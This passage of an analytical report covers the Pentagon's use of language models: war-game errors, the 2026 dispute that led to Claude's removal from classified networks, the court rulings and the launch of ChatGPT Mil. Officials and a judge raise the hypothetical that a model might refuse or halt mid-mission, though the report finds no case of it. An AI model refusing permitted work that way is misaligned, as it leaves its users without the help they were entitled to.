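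A developer can fix the first problem by having the model pass the sum to an ordinary calculator. But according to Wilcox and Pfaff, the Pentagon program that paid for Donovan's licenses had no way to fund further development, and Donovan's performance did not improve. The way the department buys software was therefore partly at fault.

Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP whom Defense One cited in its Agent Network story, thinks the problem is more fundamental. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or piece of a word it produces, however hard the question. Some problems provably need more steps than that, so a model that answers them directly has to guess. For example, ten convoys can leave a port one at a time in 3,628,800 different orders, and a model can't compare them all in a one-line reply. The argument is weaker for a model that uses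 a scheduling program. Thunderforge's agents were similarly supposed to run simulations, so Donovan's failures do not prove that Thunderforge fails in the same ways.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a later game, played on July 18, 2025, in which a team used Donovan, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, early on. Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realized this after half an hour, yet one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. The players were officers on a staff course with time to think, which is a bad sign for Tadross's idea of operators who only judge finished options.

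In an exercise on a Chinese cyberattack two weeks earlier, neither the students nor Donovan had brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf concluded that such models, by design, cannot infer what has no precedent in their data. One exercise can't support that, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and acknowledge that the technology has already advanced. GPT-4o was more than a year old when they used it. The War College also has an interest in the matter, since its authors want more investment in war games at military schools. Andrew Markoff, co-founder of the startup Smack Technologies, supported their complaint about calculation, telling Defense One in 2026 that models like Claude could not do detailed calculations of time and space, although he was selling an alternative.

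In February 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Scale AI would build benchmark tests for the Pentagon to evaluate language models. Scale AI said the tests would identify models "ready to support military applications" by checking for accurate and relevant answers in the department's own terminology. The company was thus paid to write tests for a market in which it also sold Donovan and, a year later, Thunderforge. It had relevant experience from labeling data for AI developers, and selling its own products does not mean it wrote easy tests. But a supplier has little reason to test for its own product's weaknesses, and a model can use military terms correctly and still give wrong answers, such as the wrong arrival time for a convoy.

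### What officials and vendors say on stage

Much of this reporting began at events. Defense One ran the May 2025 broadcast. In its Thunderforge story, Defense One used Adm. Sam Paparo's claim, made at a forum in Honolulu, that INDOPACOM was already "an AI-enabled headquarters". The account of small computing clusters in the Pacific came from AWS's summit in Washington.

At events, reporters can quote named people with titles on the record, and readers can later hold those people to their words. Speakers can also reveal unflattering details. Wiltse volunteered that most of the data he needed belonged to others, and Bala Selvam, the former Marine behind the Pacific project, told the AWS audience that he had hidden his colleagues' computers to learn which software they really needed. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, covered a forum named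 after the software vendor Datadog and still reported that some early results "haven't lived up to the hype".

Speakers at summits rarely mention error rates, prices or users who gave up on the product. Some of that information is secret or proprietary, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that even Congress often can't find out how well the Pentagon's AI systems work. But some of it is available from people who don't speak at summits, such as the War College's players, and the May 2025 story quoted only two vendors and one official. Reporters can also print speakers' figures without examining them. The AWS summit story describes a race against China that is "a matter of milliseconds", with China working "83 percent as quickly", and does not explain what was measured. It first assigns the new clusters to battalions and later calls them brigade-sized.

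Defense One told readers in that story that AWS makes billions selling the Pentagon cloud services that won't be available at the edge of combat. Scale AI also paid for a sponsored page on Defense One's website that advertises the 36 percent figure and requires readers to give their name, employer and job function to get the eBook. Nothing suggests that this money influenced the reporting, but a reader of a story about Scale AI would want to know about it.

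Besides drawing on the press release about Agent Network, Defense One spoke to an unnamed intelligence security official outside the program. The official was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but said that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

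## The dispute over Claude and the arrival of ChatGPT, 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's Claude was the first model the department brought onto its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). By February 2026, the Pentagon was threatening to ban Claude.

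Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* described the dispute just before a deadline of February 27, 2026. It relied on public statements by both sides and on unnamed people who knew about the talks.

### "All lawful purposes"

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to drop the bans. Amodei refused on February 26.

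Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said publicly that the department wanted neither fully autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance, but it would not sign a contract ruling them out. One reason, given in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), was that the bans had too many gray areas to be workable. For example, an analyst who searches purchased location data for one foreign agent may also be searching the movements of thousands of Americans. The Pentagon did not want the supplier to decide whether that counts as mass surveillance. It also remembered 2018, when Google left Project Maven after its employees protested. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, a commentary critical of the department, calls the damage to Maven's analysts "real and lasting".

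Anthropic argued that the law did not settle the matter. Defense One pointed out that Congress had passed no limits on autonomous weapons and that the existing limits were Pentagon policy. The Pentagon could rewrite that policy, so accepting "all lawful purposes" would have left Anthropic relying on the Pentagon's restraint.

The Pentagon threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act to use Claude without Anthropic's permission or to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would push it out of military work. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was a danger. They are logically compatible, since a buyer can depend on a supplier it does not trust, but the department could hardly have carried out both for long.

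Defense One also reported that Anthropic had weakened its general safety policy that week by replacing some hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly declared targets". The two contract limits did not change.

### Two arguments from unpredictability

Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, worried that Claude might infer what its users were doing and stop working mid-mission. According to Fortune (2026), his concern followed the January raid in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. After the raid, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, whether the model had been used in it. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. Michael said he imagined the software going down, a guardrail triggering or the model refusing a request during the next operation.

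These failures have different causes. Any supplier's software can go down, and the remedy is a second supplier. A refusal comes from how the developer trained the model and from any filters around it, so changing the contract would prevent one only if the developer also changed the product. The contract matters most when the company cuts off a customer it decides has broken the terms, a case Michael did not list there.

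Michael feared that the model's unpredictability would lead it to do nothing when troops needed it. Anthropic's executives drew the opposite conclusion from the same unpredictability, because they feared that the model would do the wrong thing. People familiar with the talks told Defense One that the company believed nobody could guarantee its models would perform safely in lethal autonomous operations, at least without meaningful human supervision.

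Michael's fear that a model might stop without warning supports Anthropic's engineering concern, since such a model is a poor choice for running a weapon alone. But the disagreement was mostly about who decides when a model is ready, because the Pentagon could accept this point and still insist that the military should make that judgment after its own tests.

The ban on mass surveillance depended less on doubts about Claude's reliability than the objection to autonomous weapons did. Executives doubted that Claude was safe for surveillance work, but Amodei also wrote that in some cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the objection to mass surveillance, because they would make the surveillance more effective.

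### Why Claude was hard to replace

Claude was one of two large generative models on the classified networks and the only frontier model. A defense official told Defense One that this was because Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy on cloud networks run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS supplies the largest part of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main cloud program, and is Anthropic's leading cloud provider.

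This matters because classified networks are separate from the public internet, so staff can't use a company's ordinary website. The company has to install a copy of its model on approved computers inside the network, which takes less adaptation if the model already runs on the same provider's equipment outside. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, xAI had partnered with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft.

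Defense One also listed the chips on which each company trains its models. The training chips matter less, because developers can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another, although the conversion takes work. The official's explanation is also incomplete, because Claude's lead was partly due to its quality. Another official conceded to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications.

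Defense One's sources named three jobs that a replacement would involve:

- Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions and the same stack of reports.
- They would have to re-examine how they shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.
- They would have to validate the new model again, by checking that it performed as the military expected.

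Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* argued instead that swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Both views can be right, because an engineer can quickly point a program at a new model, but a team that has learned where the old one makes mistakes has to learn where the new one does.

Nobody knew how large the job was, as the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. Michael had mentioned using them to summarize intelligence and predict what forces might need in a conflict, and he called Indo-Pacific Command "probably one of the premier users".

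### How the forecasts turned out

On February 27 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and said Anthropic would keep providing its services for "no more than six months", as quoted in Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026). He made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 2.

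Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, who now led the CDAO, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Nine days later, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that the military was using Claude "extensively" in the war and that some federal leaders privately wanted to keep it.

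Defense One initially forecast that a blacklisting could leave the military without a tool as powerful as Claude on its classified networks for three months or longer. The phase-out prevented that gap because Claude stayed in use until other models were ready. But the forecast was a good estimate of how long replacement would take. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early June, more than three months after the ban.

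The second estimate, also from people familiar with the dispute, was that replacing the capability would take twelve months or longer. This now looks too long, since the work took roughly seven months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Michael's remarks on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC story, put the delay at about two months past the original target of the end of August, but October 5 is little more than one month past it. Capacity, a trade publication, had relayed an estimate of up to 18 months from users inside the department.

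Claude's removal is easier to confirm than whether other models have adequately replaced it. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster, but he had championed the break and gave no test results. His claim may still be true, since all these models improved between February and September, and the twelve-month estimate could not have accounted for that.

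In the third forecast, a Defense Department official expected more frontier models to be widely available on GenAI.mil before summer. They arrived on August 31. Defense One contrasted this prediction with the twelve-month estimate, but the two concerned different networks. GenAI.mil was for unclassified work, so new models there would not have replaced Claude on classified networks.

In September, Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. This is a stronger argument than the one about a mid-mission refusal, and a buyer could have acted on it without blacklisting anyone.

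### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. In late August she ruled for Anthropic, finding the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

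The other challenge went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and on September 25 Anthropic lost by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to designate a company that refused these uses, and rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael had made essentially the same argument in February. The court accepted the fear as reasonable but did not find that Claude had ever stopped in the middle of a mission.

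On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth did not give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials supported the request. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, describes them as bipartisan, although the three most prominent members she names (Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan) all served Democratic presidents. The former officials called the security rationale a pretext, partly because the department announced the penalty on social media before it produced a formal justification. Hegseth's post did come four days before his determination, but that sequence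 alone does not prove the motive.

The petition was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic could remove the label, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in business, but would probably not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

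### ChatGPT Mil

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its only model. In *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, Lopez (2025) writes that some employees thought the first pop-up invitation might be a cybersecurity test, until posters and an email from Hegseth confirmed it was real. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan.

Tucker reported the arrival of OpenAI's model on August 31, 2026, in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, which also ran in Nextgov. ChatGPT Mil is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government still has to protect, such as some maintenance records. Work on it had started in February. In June, OpenAI expected to launch it in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026), so it arrived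 about eight weeks late.

A defense official who spoke to Tucker preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. An OpenAI official suggested using ChatGPT to plan disaster response, reconcile supply and maintenance updates, and draft transportation requirements. Most of these uses are close to the paperwork tasks that Martell had been willing to accept in 2023. Tucker also reported that the Pentagon had not announced any deployment of xAI's model, Grok, on the platform, but the department launched it there later that day.

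Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, which is weaker than agreeing not to. Tucker noted the tension with the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute that it should be able to use AI products as it likes. In February, OpenAI had said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its safeguards on the platform would support "all lawful uses".

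OpenAI also said ChatGPT is a bad fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. That is true for a drone or a cut-off unit, but a headquarters has both. By September, according to Michael, people using Maven were already working with ChatGPT on systems separate from GenAI.mil. The assurance Tucker reported therefore covers only the GenAI.mil portal, not all military use of OpenAI's models.

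### How many people use it

The official figures for GenAI.mil are inconsistent. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported two figures that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave on September 22. He still put the number who had ever used the platform at 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million, and estimated that half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. A weekly count can't exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so Mazol's total may have been old, or the two officials may have counted differently.

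Mazol also said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. Much of the enormous growth this implies came before GenAI.mil. The Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, reached 80,000 users in its first three months in 2024 and 700,000 before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

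Some of the use is also compulsory. The Navy ordered its organizations to move to GenAI.mil by April 30. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another said they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not connect to an inbox or let them build agents. Yet in April the Pentagon had said its workforce had created 100,000 agents on the platform. The word "agent" may cover anything from a saved set of instructions to a program that acts by itself.

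### What the security tests covered

The subheading of Tucker's story credits the launch to "months of security testing". A former defense official who had taken part in such tests explained the process to him. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment where the model runs. This includes finding computing power, keeping track of users and what each may see, and assembling the data. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

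ChatGPT Mil also met Impact Level 5, a Pentagon standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that Navy rules still forbid entering personally identifiable or health information. OpenAI said that data from the platform stays in the government's environment and is not used to train its public models.

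These measures protect the data and the network but don't check whether the answers are right. If a logistics officer asked ChatGPT Mil to reconcile two lists of spare parts and it left out a shipment, the system would still pass every test the former official described, because no secret had leaked and no attacker had entered. An accuracy test would give the model many pairs of lists with known differences and count how many differences it missed. Tucker and Military Times reported no such test, though the Pentagon may have run one without publishing it.

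An expert identified as Withers warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that people may trust these systems too much, a worry Martell also had in 2023. Official approval could add to that risk if users assume that "secure" means "correct".

The department's best example of the platform's value also has no reported error count. In May, the department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Military Times reported that this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.
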